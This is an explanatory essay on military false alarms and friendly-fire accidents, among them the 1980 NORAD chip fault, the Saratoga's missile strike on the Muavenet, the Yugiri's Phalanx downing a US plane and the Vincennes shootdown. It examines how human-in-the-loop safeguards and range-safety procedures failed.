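At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller had the bomber crews run to their aircraft and start their engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before a watch officer in the Pentagon stopped it, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took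 off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat.

The accident began with a routine check of the communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Nobody was simulating an attack, and a separate test site would not have prevented the fault. In both accidents, however, NORAD was using the live warning system for a routine technical task.

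The chip's errors were easier to recognise than the test scenario. In *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980) notes that different command centres displayed different numbers at different times. The counts also fluctuated in a way no real attack would produce, and the sensors had again detected nothing.

To find the fault, NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June and waited for the error to return. It returned on the afternoon of 6 June, while the system was still connected to SAC, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The error came from a faulty chip, so a copy of the system at another site with a working chip could not have reproduced it.

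In August Brown gave Carter a more cautious assessment than he had the previous November. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) he blamed the circuit, software that did not check messages for errors, and the lack of any way for the NORAD crew to see what it was sending. The people best qualified to spot the mistake had assumed that the other command posts saw the same data. Brown now agreed with outside experts that nobody was likely to make such a large system completely failure-proof.

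NORAD added stronger error checks, an alarm that sounded whenever a warning message went out, and a new format for line checks that could not be mistaken for an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before sending crews to their bombers. The controllers had been good at recognising false data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater worried that they might not have coped with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of errors, while everyone was looking for the fault.

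Hart and Goldwater were sure that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO was more concerned when it testified to Congress in 1985, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By then NORAD had replaced the chip and moved its tests, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of that testimony, reported that false events had not stopped.

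## The USS Saratoga drill that fired live missiles, 1992

In October 1992, sailors on the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two live missiles at a Turkish destroyer during a drill. NORAD's officers had recognised the false attack of 1979 by comparing their screens with satellites and radars, but the Saratoga's sailors had nothing to compare their orders with. The weapon was not autonomous, and the equipment worked properly. An officer approved the attack and a sailor pressed the button, so the accident tests the claim that a person in the loop prevents this kind of error. The day after the accident, a Pentagon official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* called it "a problem of humans-in-the-loop".

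### A war game in the Aegean

The exercise, Display Determination 1992, divided the ships of several NATO navies into two sides. The Brown force was to land troops at Saros Bay in Turkey, and the Green force was to stop it. *Aketepe v. United States* (1996), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over the accident, sets out facts that both parties accepted. Admiral Jeremy Boorda, who commanded the exercise, ordered the two forces to seek out and destroy each other, but every attack was supposed to be simulated. The Saratoga was in the Brown force, and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, an American ship from the Second World War, was in the Green force.

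The most detailed account comes from the Naval Safety Command, the US Navy's safety organisation, which drew mainly on the Navy's court of inquiry. The exercise's mock-battle phase began at midnight on 2 October. At about 20:30 the evening before, the officer in charge of the Saratoga's combat direction centre, where officers control the ship's weapons, decided to start the phase with a simulated missile attack on three Green ships. The ship's captain and the admiral commanding the battle group approved the plan, the admiral only about 25 minutes before the drill. The weapon was the Sea Sparrow, a 12-foot missile designed to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles. A naval officer told the Los Angeles Times that launching one took eight steps, with "numerous checks and balances".

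The missile team was asleep. Standing orders from the battle group's staff required a wartime watch throughout the deployment, but the Saratoga's rules for the combat direction centre left the missile system's targeting console unstaffed during that watch. The Naval Safety Command says an operator on duty there would have known all about the exercise. Instead, the officers had to wake someone who had heard none of the evening's talk about it.

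### From the wake-up call to the launch

Shortly after 23:30 the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, telephoned a supervisor to get the missile stations manned. The supervisor woke two sailors who slept beside the rear launcher because the ship was short of bunks. One of them thought at first, from what the supervisor said, that this was an exercise, although the crew had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. At 23:38 the officer rang again and said that if the team did not hurry, he would call air defence over the ship's loudspeakers. The supervisor repeated this warning when he woke the man who would operate the targeting console.

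This target operator reached the combat direction centre at 23:45 and found that his headset was missing. At about the same time, a lieutenant telephoned the two sailors at the launcher and told them to start tracking ships. His urgent tone made them feel that the threat was real. Finding another headset took several minutes, during which nobody briefed the target operator. The tactical action officer told him only to "take" the three ships, a word meant for real engagements.

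At 23:52 the target operator passed the three targets to the launcher. A minute later he asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The ship's weapons coordinator relayed the request to the tactical action officer, who granted it. When the order reached the launcher, one of the two sailors there asked, "Is this the real thing?" The target operator answered, "Yes, this is real world." He did not check with either officer, though both were with him in the combat direction centre.

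One of the sailors then went to the launcher and set its switches to "arm". He could hear jets on the deck preparing to take off, which also suggested a real attack. At midnight his colleague at the firing console readied seven missiles. At 00:02 the tactical action officer asked how soon the crew could fire and was told 45 seconds. A minute later he gave the order "free and take". The sailor at the firing console reported that he was preparing to fire, waited for the target operator to acknowledge, and pressed the button. Two missiles left at 00:04:41 and 00:04:43. When the target operator reported the launch, the reply was, "What do you mean, birds away?!"

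The missiles reached the Muavenet 17 seconds after launch. The Sea Sparrow could destroy itself if it locked onto a friendly ship, but a naval officer told the Los Angeles Times that the short distance and the missile's speed may have made this feature useless.

*Lest We Forget* (2009), an article on a Turkish naval blog, summarises the Turkish navy prosecutor's report. The first missile destroyed the bridge. The second exploded in the air, probably because of the first blast, and showered the ship with fragments. A fire started beside the ammunition for an anti-submarine weapon, and the crew threw other explosives overboard while they fought the fire.

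The explosions killed five people, including the captain, Kudret Güngör. The Naval Safety Command counts 13 others seriously injured. The Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* reports 15 injured. A ship history from the Naval Sea Systems Command lists 22 wounded and four dead. Some of these counts may include lighter injuries, but that cannot explain the difference in deaths.

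### Two meanings of "arm and tune"

The missile crew had learned that "arm and tune" meant preparing the missiles for a real launch. Neither the tactical action officer nor the weapons coordinator knew this, so they treated the target operator's request to arm and tune as one more step in the simulation and approved it. Their approval misled him further because, as far as he knew, the request made sense only in a real attack.

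People in the combat direction centre and at the launcher might have discovered the misunderstanding if they had been able to hear each other, but they were on separate circuits. The target operator, who talked to the launcher on its circuit, was the only voice link between them during the firing sequence. The officers in the centre did not hear the sailor at the launcher ask whether the attack was real, and the sailor could not ask them directly.

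The question was the right one, but the answer was nearly worthless as evidence. The target operator had also been asleep half an hour earlier and had drawn his conclusion from the same hurry and vocabulary. He would have said "yes" whether the attack was real or simulated. The jets were equally uninformative, since carriers also launch aircraft in exercises. By Bayes's rule, each new sign left the odds of a real attack almost unchanged, although the sailors probably felt more certain each time. The agreement between NORAD's screens in 1979 had been weak evidence for a similar reason.

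The court of inquiry did not blame the two sailors at the launcher. They could not independently determine whether a target was friendly or hostile, or even which ships they were tracking. The inquiry described the man who fired as the "trigger", directed by others "and little else". He was formally a human in the loop because the missiles could not be launched without him, but he was in no position to judge the attack.

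The tactical action officer, who had the authority to approve an attack, knew that this one was simulated but not that his orders were preparing live missiles. The sailor at the firing console knew the missiles were live but did not know the attack was simulated. A person approved every step, yet nobody knowingly approved a real attack on the Muavenet. The approval would have worked as a safeguard only if one person had known both facts or the two men had been able to talk to each other.

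The Saratoga's crew was competent by the Navy's own standards. An inspector had ranked the ship's combat direction centre first among the carriers he had visited, and the operations department had won an award as the best on any east-coast carrier. The parties to the lawsuit agreed that briefing the target operator could have prevented the launch, as could officers who knew what the crew's terms meant. But another well-regarded ship could have made the same mistake, because the Navy had no standard procedure for such a drill and no rule requiring anyone to repeat the words "this is a drill". No naval school took responsibility for teaching how to operate a carrier's defensive missiles. Of the four officers most directly involved, only the weapons coordinator had attended a formal course for the job, and even that course had not covered the vital steps of firing a weapon.

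### The inquiry's remedies

Two days after the accident, the Navy suspended use of the Sea Sparrow, except where operations required it. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* reported that the order affected dozens of warships that relied on the missile for defence. The court of inquiry looked for more lasting changes and made ten recommendations, most of them about terminology, training and who should be on watch.

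The inquiry recommended that a board agree on standard phrases for all carriers and that schools teach them to both officers and missile crews. It also asked for two checklists in the missile system's manual, one for firing and one for training without firing. Officers would have to show that they knew the difference before they qualified. These proposals address the cause, because the tactical action officer would have refused permission eleven minutes before the launch if he had known what "arm and tune" meant. A checklist could also have required someone to confirm that the launcher's switches were off. The Saratoga had no set procedure for doing this before a drill.

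The inquiry also recommended that crews repeat orders back over the telephone. This catches misheard words, but it would probably not have helped on the Saratoga, where everyone heard "arm and tune" correctly but the officers did not understand it. The recommendation to keep the missile stations manned during the normal wartime watch seems more useful, because the crew would then have known about the exercise before anyone gave an order.

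The inquiry also asked for new control equipment that would connect the stations and give the two officers *command by negation*, which in the navy's usage means that an action goes ahead unless a superior forbids it. This would let an officer in the combat direction centre stop a launch the crew was about to make. The inquiry thought that the captain and the officer who had planned the drill should also have monitored the firing sequence, so that they could cancel a mistaken order.

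Until the missiles were in the air, the officers believed that the crew was only simulating a launch, so they would have had no reason to use a veto. The more important half of the recommendation may therefore have been the connection between the stations, since an officer who heard "Is this the real thing?" could have answered correctly. About ten minutes passed between that question and the launch, far longer than the crew of a Phalanx gets to catch a mistake.

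The Naval Safety Command reports that the Navy has since upgraded the hardware and introduced standard terms and checklists. It adds that sailors still pass orders by voice between separate circuits in gun and missile systems, and that the Navy still has near misses with the same causes.

### How much should the crew know?

In September 1994, some of the Muavenet's sailors and the families of two of the dead sued the United States. The suit included 299 claims for injury and two for wrongful death, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997). The plaintiffs argued that the Navy had been negligent, above all because nobody told the missile crew that the attack was a drill. The government replied that a court could not decide this without reviewing how the Navy trains its forces, a matter the U.S. Constitution leaves to Congress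 and the president.

The Turkish sailors pointed out that another court had been willing to consider claims over an Iranian airliner shot down by the American cruiser USS Vincennes. The trial judge, Harvey Schlesinger, thought the comparison failed because the sailors were not civilians and had been serving in a military exercise under an American admiral.

In January 1996 Schlesinger declined to judge the case. He wrote that the court could not determine "what level of information would be required to render the drill safe" while keeping it useful as a test of the Navy's readiness for battle. He also did not want to interfere with the government's effort to compensate the sailors through voluntary payments to Turkey.

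The appeals court agreed in February 1997. It wrote that training involves a trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness, and that judges lack the standards to say whether the Navy had struck the right balance. A court could not call the Navy negligent for failing to tell every member of the missile team that the exercise was a drill without deciding how closely a drill needs to resemble a battle. The court also did not want to rule on whether the team should have demanded confirmation of the order to fire. It quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that obedience must be "virtually reflex with no time for debate or reflection".

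The Navy's own inquiry had been less reluctant and criticised the target operator for not questioning his superiors. The Naval Safety Command now lists a "questioning attitude" among the principles that could have prevented the accident. That attitude is hard to reconcile with the need to obey orders quickly. The Sea Sparrow is designed to stop missiles that arrive within moments, so a crew that stops to question every order may lose a ship to a real attack. But in this case the three ships were three miles away and had shown no sign of attacking, so the operator had plenty of time to check the order with the officer across the room.

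Both courts described a real trade-off, since warning a crew about a drill spoils any test of how it reacts to a surprise attack. But the Saratoga's officers were probably not weighing that trade-off, because their drill was meant to start the new phase with a simulated attack on the Green ships. The inquiry treated the missing briefing as a failure by the officer who planned the drill, not as a deliberate attempt at realism. Telling the sailors when they woke up that it was a drill would have affected the exercise very little.

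The courts' reasoning leaves out another way to make drills that do depend on surprise safe, which is to ensure that the launcher cannot fire. The crew can then believe that an attack is real without harming anyone. The surprise launch order at the start of *WarGames*, for example, is safe only if turning the keys does nothing. The Saratoga's launcher had a switch that could have provided this protection, but the sailors who controlled it believed the attack was real, so they armed the launcher. A lock would have been a separate safeguard only if someone who knew about the drill had held the key. Even then, the ship could not use that launcher immediately if a real attack came during the drill.

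Schlesinger's ruling records that both sides accepted that the firing was not deliberate. The sailors' lawyers had every reason to look for evidence of intent, and they agreed that there was none. Many people in Turkey were less sure. *Amerikan Uçak Gemisi Saratoga’nın Muavenet Muhribini Vurması* (Korkmaz, 2023), a study of Turkish press coverage, describes a public debate over whether the Americans had meant to hit the ship.

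According to Korkmaz, eight American sailors and officers received warnings. The Muavenet never returned to service. In December, Stars and Stripes (1992), the US military newspaper, cited a Turkish report that the United States was offering a frigate worth $175 million to replace the ship.

### The F-14 pilot and "red and free"

Five years before the Muavenet accident, a fighter from the Saratoga shot down an American aircraft in an earlier exercise of the same series. The War Zone's *The Bizarre Story Of How A Navy F-14 Shot Down* describes the events of 22 September 1987. Lieutenant Timothy Dorsey, the 25-year-old pilot of a Navy F-14, had expected to fly beside a senior pilot against two mock attackers. Shortly before take-off he learned he would fly without a second fighter, and once in the air he heard that his mission had changed. The carrier sent him north to intercept an RF-4C, a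 US Air Force reconnaissance jet on its way to make a simulated attack on the Saratoga.

Dorsey found the jet refuelling from an American tanker and followed it for about 15 minutes, unsure whether it was the attacker he was looking for. When the jet began its attack run, he and Edmund Holland, the officer in his back seat, asked the carrier for their weapons status. The carrier answered "red and free", which in combat permits a crew to fire. Dorsey asked whether the carrier really wanted him to shoot, and Holland told him to do so. Holland evidently meant a pretend shot, because he can be heard on a recording from the F-14 announcing a "simulated" missile launch. Dorsey apparently didn't hear that word and fired a real Sidewinder missile. Holland had missed the warning on his display that the missile was ready to fire.

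The missile blew off the RF-4C's tail. The jet's two crew members, Michael Ross and Michael Sprouse, ejected at about 630 miles per hour, and a helicopter from the Saratoga picked them up. Ross later needed 32 operations on his back.

This too was a mode error, and it closely resembles the Muavenet accident. In both cases the plan changed at short notice, and someone on the carrier gave a combat order without adding "exercise" or "simulated". The person who fired had doubts and raised them with a colleague, who either knew no more or meant something else by the reply. The Naval Safety Command names assumptions and informal communication as primary factors in both accidents.

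Dorsey's training may also have contributed. He told the Navy board that examined him that he had once failed a simulated mission because he did not act decisively enough after hearing "red and free". If so, the Navy had taught him to react to the phrase at once, and he did so in an exercise where it meant something else. Realistic training creates this risk even when the drill is not meant to surprise anyone.

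The big difference is that Dorsey had more to go on than the sailor at the Saratoga's firing console, who had only the target operator's word. Dorsey had seen an American jet taking fuel from an American tanker, which is very hard to explain if the jet is hostile. He told the board that he had suspected a hijacking because pilots in his squadron had been discussing stolen military aircraft, but the board doubted this because he had seen the refueling. He could also have asked the carrier one more question by radio.

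The Navy therefore judged Dorsey more harshly than it judged the missile crew. Boorda, who commanded the battle group in 1987, called the shooting "the consequence of a deliberate act" and wrote that Dorsey had reacted "in a purely mechanical manner". The board let Dorsey keep his pilot's wings but barred him from flying Navy aircraft. Time's *Senate Shoots Down Wayward Navy Pilot’s Promotion to Admiral* reported that the Navy nominated him for admiral in 2012 and the Senate let the nomination lapse.

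The harsher verdict seems fair to the extent that Dorsey ignored good evidence, but it may have distracted from the order he received. Vice Admiral Kendall Moranville, who commanded the American fleet in the Mediterranean, wrote that the Navy had to rely on pilots' self-discipline and judgement to prevent such incidents because "we have no other choice". The Navy could at least have required controllers to say "exercise" whenever they cleared a crew to fire during one. In 1992, in an exercise under Boorda's overall command, the Saratoga's tactical action officer ordered "free and take" without saying "exercise".

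## Live-fire exercises in which the weapon hit the wrong target

The Saratoga's missile crew mistook an exercise for combat. In four live-fire exercises nobody made that mistake, but the weapon still hit something other than the practice target: an American plane in 1996, a Russian airliner in 2001, a row of South African gun crews in 2007 and an Iranian ship in 2020.

### How a Phalanx finds and fires at a target

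The Phalanx is a *close-in weapon system*, meant for missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* describes how it works. A search radar looks for approaching objects, and a computer evaluates whether each one is a threat. A second radar then tracks the chosen object and aims the gun. This radar also follows the outgoing shells, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim. The system stops firing once it detects that the target has been destroyed.

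In automatic mode the gun goes through all these steps by itself, but an operator at a control panel can override it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". In manual mode the computer recommends firing, but the gun fires only on the operator's command, which puts a human "in the loop". In both modes the computer picks out the target from radar echoes.

### The Yugiri and the plane towing its target

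On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx guns about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, during the multinational naval exercise RIMPAC. An American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack plane, approached at 700 feet and 340 knots, towing a target about six feet long. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the Yugiri's crew was supposed to identify the plane before finding and shooting at the target. Instead, a Phalanx fired at the plane at 50 rounds a second. The engines caught fire and the hydraulics failed. The pilot, William Royster, and the bombardier, Keith Douglas, ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

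The plane was flying low and fast towards the ship, like the threats the Phalanx gun is designed to stop, and it came within range before the target it was towing. Both were moving at the same speed, so they could not be told apart by speed. The towed target was made of radar-reflecting material to help the gun lock on, but the plane was far bigger and probably returned a strong echo too.

Sources disagree about how far the target was behind the U.S. jet that the Japanese navy shot down by mistake in 1996. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) quotes Toshinori Yanagiya, the Japanese official in charge of military training, as saying the cable was only 100 yards long, although planes often tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles. Aviation Safety Network's unofficial entry, *ASN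 Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres, or roughly 3.5 miles.

The distance between the plane and the target affects who was to blame. At 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles behind the plane trails it by more than 20 seconds, which gives a crew time to let the plane pass before firing. A target 100 yards behind trails it by half a second, and no crew could have fired at it safely, so the main mistake would have been the plan. The longer distances are more believable, since it is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to fly 100 yards ahead of a target for a gun like this.

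Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. They said the American-made gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996). Japan's naval chief later ruled this out and blamed human error, as Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES* reported. In October the Japanese Defense Agency reported that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

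The gunnery officer skipped contacting the plane, the only independent check mentioned in the finding. Contact would have been a way to tell the plane from the target without relying on the gun's radar. The captain could have cancelled the order only if he had known then that nobody had spoken to the pilot. After that there was very little time, because a Phalanx on its most sensitive setting can fire two seconds after it detects a target.

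The finding, as reported, does not establish which mode the gun was in or what happened to the programmed safeguard. If the gun was in manual mode, the officer approved an attack on an object the computer had selected, but if it was in automatic mode, his order allowed the gun to select its own target. If the safeguard existed, either the crew had not set it or it did not work, and disciplining two officers would not have fixed the problem.

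Later versions of the Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras that point where the gun points. The manufacturer added them mainly for shooting at boats and other slow targets. They also show crews what the gun is aiming at, which helps avoid friendly fire, according to The War Zone, but an operator still needs time to look at the picture.

### Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired an S-200 anti-aircraft missile at an unmanned target aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* records that the missile missed, homed in on Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 and exploded about 15 metres above it. The airliner, flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, crashed into the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board.

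The soldiers chose the target aircraft, but the missile followed the airliner. An S-200 steers towards radar waves that a station on the ground bounces off the target. If it misses, it can pick up the reflection from another aircraft farther along the beam. The missile was designed to hit large aircraft at high altitude, and the airliner was flying at 11,100 metres.

Several unfamiliar conditions may have contributed to the miss. Kyiv Post's *Anatomy of a disaster* reports that Ukraine was using this range for the first time, with a new targeting radar and a new automatic data link, and had not test-fired an anti-aircraft missile for two years. But the miss was fatal because the organisers had closed too small an area. They planned to keep all launches within 39 kilometres and closed the airspace to about 90 kilometres out to sea, which allowed for a missile that flew somewhat too far but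 not for one that flew as far as it could. The airliner was about 240 kilometres away, on an international air route.

The missile flew for about three minutes, going by the Kyiv Post's timings. In principle, the crew could have switched off the radar guiding it if anyone had realised what the missile was following. Whether they really had that option is part of a later dispute over the investigation by the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-led air safety body. Andriy Kozlov, a lawyer for the Ukrainian government, complained that in one place the committee's report described control over the missile as lost, and in another it described a radar following the airliner until the warhead exploded. If the second description is right, the soldiers at the radar could have stopped the missile but probably did not know they needed to.

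Ukraine first denied responsibility. Eight days after the crash, the head of its Security Council conceded that an S-200 might have hit the plane unintentionally, according to ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* (2001). The defence minister then apologised, and between 2003 and 2005 the government paid the victims' relatives $15.6 million, as Kyiv Post later reported.

In court, however, Ukraine argued that no missile had hit the plane. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash* describes a lawsuit that four Israeli families lost on appeal in Kiev. The appeals court upheld an earlier ruling that the committee's findings did not support its conclusion. Despite the headline, the court did not consider what had caused the crash. Kozlov pointed out that the committee's documents gave launch times that differed by up to a minute, and that searchers had found no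 parts of a missile. Some of the bodies contained small metal balls like those in an S-200 warhead, but he said the balls varied, whereas those in a warhead are usually identical. He suggested they could have come from another explosive device.

These objections may show that the investigators were careless, but they do not make the missile an unlikely cause. For Kozlov's alternative to be true, an unrelated explosion that also scattered metal balls must have destroyed an airliner within minutes of an S-200 launch in the same region.

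### The "robot" gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others at the army's training centre in Lohatla. Writers on military robots often cite the accident. Within days, MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* attributed the deaths to a robot, and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility that a software glitch was responsible. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), an early newspaper report, describes a computerised gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

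In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister gave parliament a quite different account. He said that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which the crew points the gun at the target and clamps the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second.

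Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the length of the burst as an eighth of a second. A single barrel would have had to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute, more than twice the rate of the Yugiri's six-barrelled Phalanx, so the minister's "under a second" is easier to believe. Even a full second would have been too short for an officer to intervene. The last opportunity to prevent the accident came after the repair, when someone could have checked the gun's movement before the crew fired it again with seven other crews beside it.

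The crew had aimed at a target on the ground before the gun moved. No computer had selected the soldiers as targets, and nobody had mistaken them for targets. A board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever for selecting hand or motor drive. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and training without live ammunition.

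The police agreed that the cause was mechanical, and both investigations ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence and thought the accident was avoidable. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, quotes his view that the gun lacked its end-stops, which physically prevent it from turning beyond a chosen arc and cut its power. Both explanations could be true, since a broken connection would explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops would explain why it could turn so far. If Young was right about the end-stops, the army had left out an inexpensive safeguard against this kind of failure.

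Calling the gun a "robot" therefore misleads people about the danger and the computer's role. The crews at Lohatla were not using the gun's electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. The computer was a possible safeguard in that mode, though it might not have helped with a broken gearbox connection.

### The Konarak

On 10 May 2020, an anti-ship missile hit the Iranian support ship Konarak while it was putting out targets for other ships in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. The missile was a Noor fired by the frigate Jamaran, according to *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020). Despite that title, The Iran Primer's *Iranian Warship Struck by Friendly Fire* reports that the ship was badly damaged but stayed afloat and was towed back to port.

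The usual explanation is that the Konarak was still too close to the target it had released. Iran International's *Iranian Navy* adds that this caused the missile to lock onto the ship. A Noor uses its own radar to find a ship in the last part of its flight, so it has to distinguish between objects that are close together, as the Yugiri's gun had to distinguish between the plane and its target. The Jamaran's crew chose the area and the moment to fire, but the missile's radar determined which object it would hit.

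If this account is right, the failure was procedural, and anyone with the authority to delay the launch could have prevented it by asking the Konarak for its position. The evidence is weaker than for the Yugiri, though. Iran's navy announced an investigation, but its statements gave no details of the cause, and Janes attributes the story about the safe distance to unofficial reports. Iranian state television also reported the story, which makes it more credible because it reflects badly on the navy.

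### Firing arcs, distance and clear airspace

Unlike commanders in war, the organisers of an exercise can decide in advance what will be within the weapon's reach. Safety rules for firing ranges therefore try to keep people out of reach, so that nobody is hit if a weapon fires at the wrong object or a gun turns by itself.

One safeguard is to limit the directions in which a gun may fire. Instructions for American naval gunnery officers, published by the Federation of American Scientists, require a firing plan to list safe bearings and the procedure for ceasing fire. A check-sight observer watches where the gun is pointing. On the Yugiri, the plane approached from the left, so the crew could have waited until it had crossed to the right and then fired only to the left, where the target still was. This works with a tow cable miles long but not with one of 100 yards. End-stops physically prevent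 the gun from turning past the limit, whether it is aimed at the wrong target or a pin has broken.

Distance protects people when a shot goes in the wrong direction or too far. The U.S. Army's *Range Safety* sets a "surface danger zone" for each weapon, the area that its projectiles and fragments may reach. Keeping this area clear is harder at sea, where the ships taking part move. In October 1989, during a gunnery exercise off Virginia, projectiles or fragments from a Phalanx on the American cargo ship El Paso killed an officer on another ship in the exercise, the Iwo Jima.

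The danger zone of a long-range missile covers a large area of airspace. To protect air traffic, the Ukrainian organisers would have had to close a busy air route more than 200 kilometres away or have a reliable way to destroy a missile that left the planned area.

The UK Ministry of Defence adds checks for air-defence guns on ranges. The officer in charge needs confirmation that each gun is correctly set, and must know how to stop every automated gun from firing. Before any shooting, the aircraft towing the target should make a dry run past the guns. By tracking this pass without firing, a crew can see whether its gun locks onto the target or the aircraft. The result holds only for that pass, so the crew must still confirm the aircraft's position on every pass.

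## Wartime misidentification: USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, and in 2003 US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. The crews knew they were in real combat, but they or their computers had misidentified the aircraft as attackers. These errors are related to the exercise accidents because crews learn in drills what an attack looks like and how fast to respond, and they bring those habits to war.

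### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, sets out the crew's reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark the year before, and revised rules made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier. Intelligence reports predicted trouble around the 4 July holiday, and standing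 instructions labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides the ship's missiles. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to. The captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key himself, which made him a human in the loop.

Shortly after the airliner took off, the sailor in charge of identification saw an IFF reply in Mode 2, which military aircraft use, with a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner could reply only in Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use. The sailor's equipment sent its queries to a fixed area until he moved that area by hand, and he left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The Mode 2 reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

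The ship's computers recorded the radar data and many of the buttons the crew pressed. The recordings contradict the message that the ship sent after the shooting:

| | Ship's recordings at launch | Ship's message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IFF Mode 2 (military) | no reply | code 1100, linked to F-14s |
| IFF Mode 3 (civil and military) | code 6760 | code 6675 |
| Altitude | about 13,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
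| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet on its way down, about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Fogarty thought one sailor had remembered this altitude but placed it too early.

But the reports of a descent had begun before Rogers fired. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about aircraft. He called out updates whenever the ship's internal voice circuit was free and was shouting by the end, although his own display showed the aircraft climbing steadily. Rogers's main air-defence adviser could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he reported the descent as fact. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screen Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

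Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the shared circuit, their agreement added as little evidence as the agreement between NORAD's screens in 1979.

Several people had a chance to stop the attack. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody pursued it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner and telling an officer, who did not remember this. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship, and turned his attention to another one. Rogers's superior in Bahrain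 approved the attack on condition that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data to check what Rogers told him.

### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's reports differed so much from the recordings. The two arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously rejects or distorts data that do not fit. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking the ship, and an attacking fighter would probably descend and speed up.

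Fogarty's report also allows for a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect an attack are more likely to interpret a falling number as a dive.

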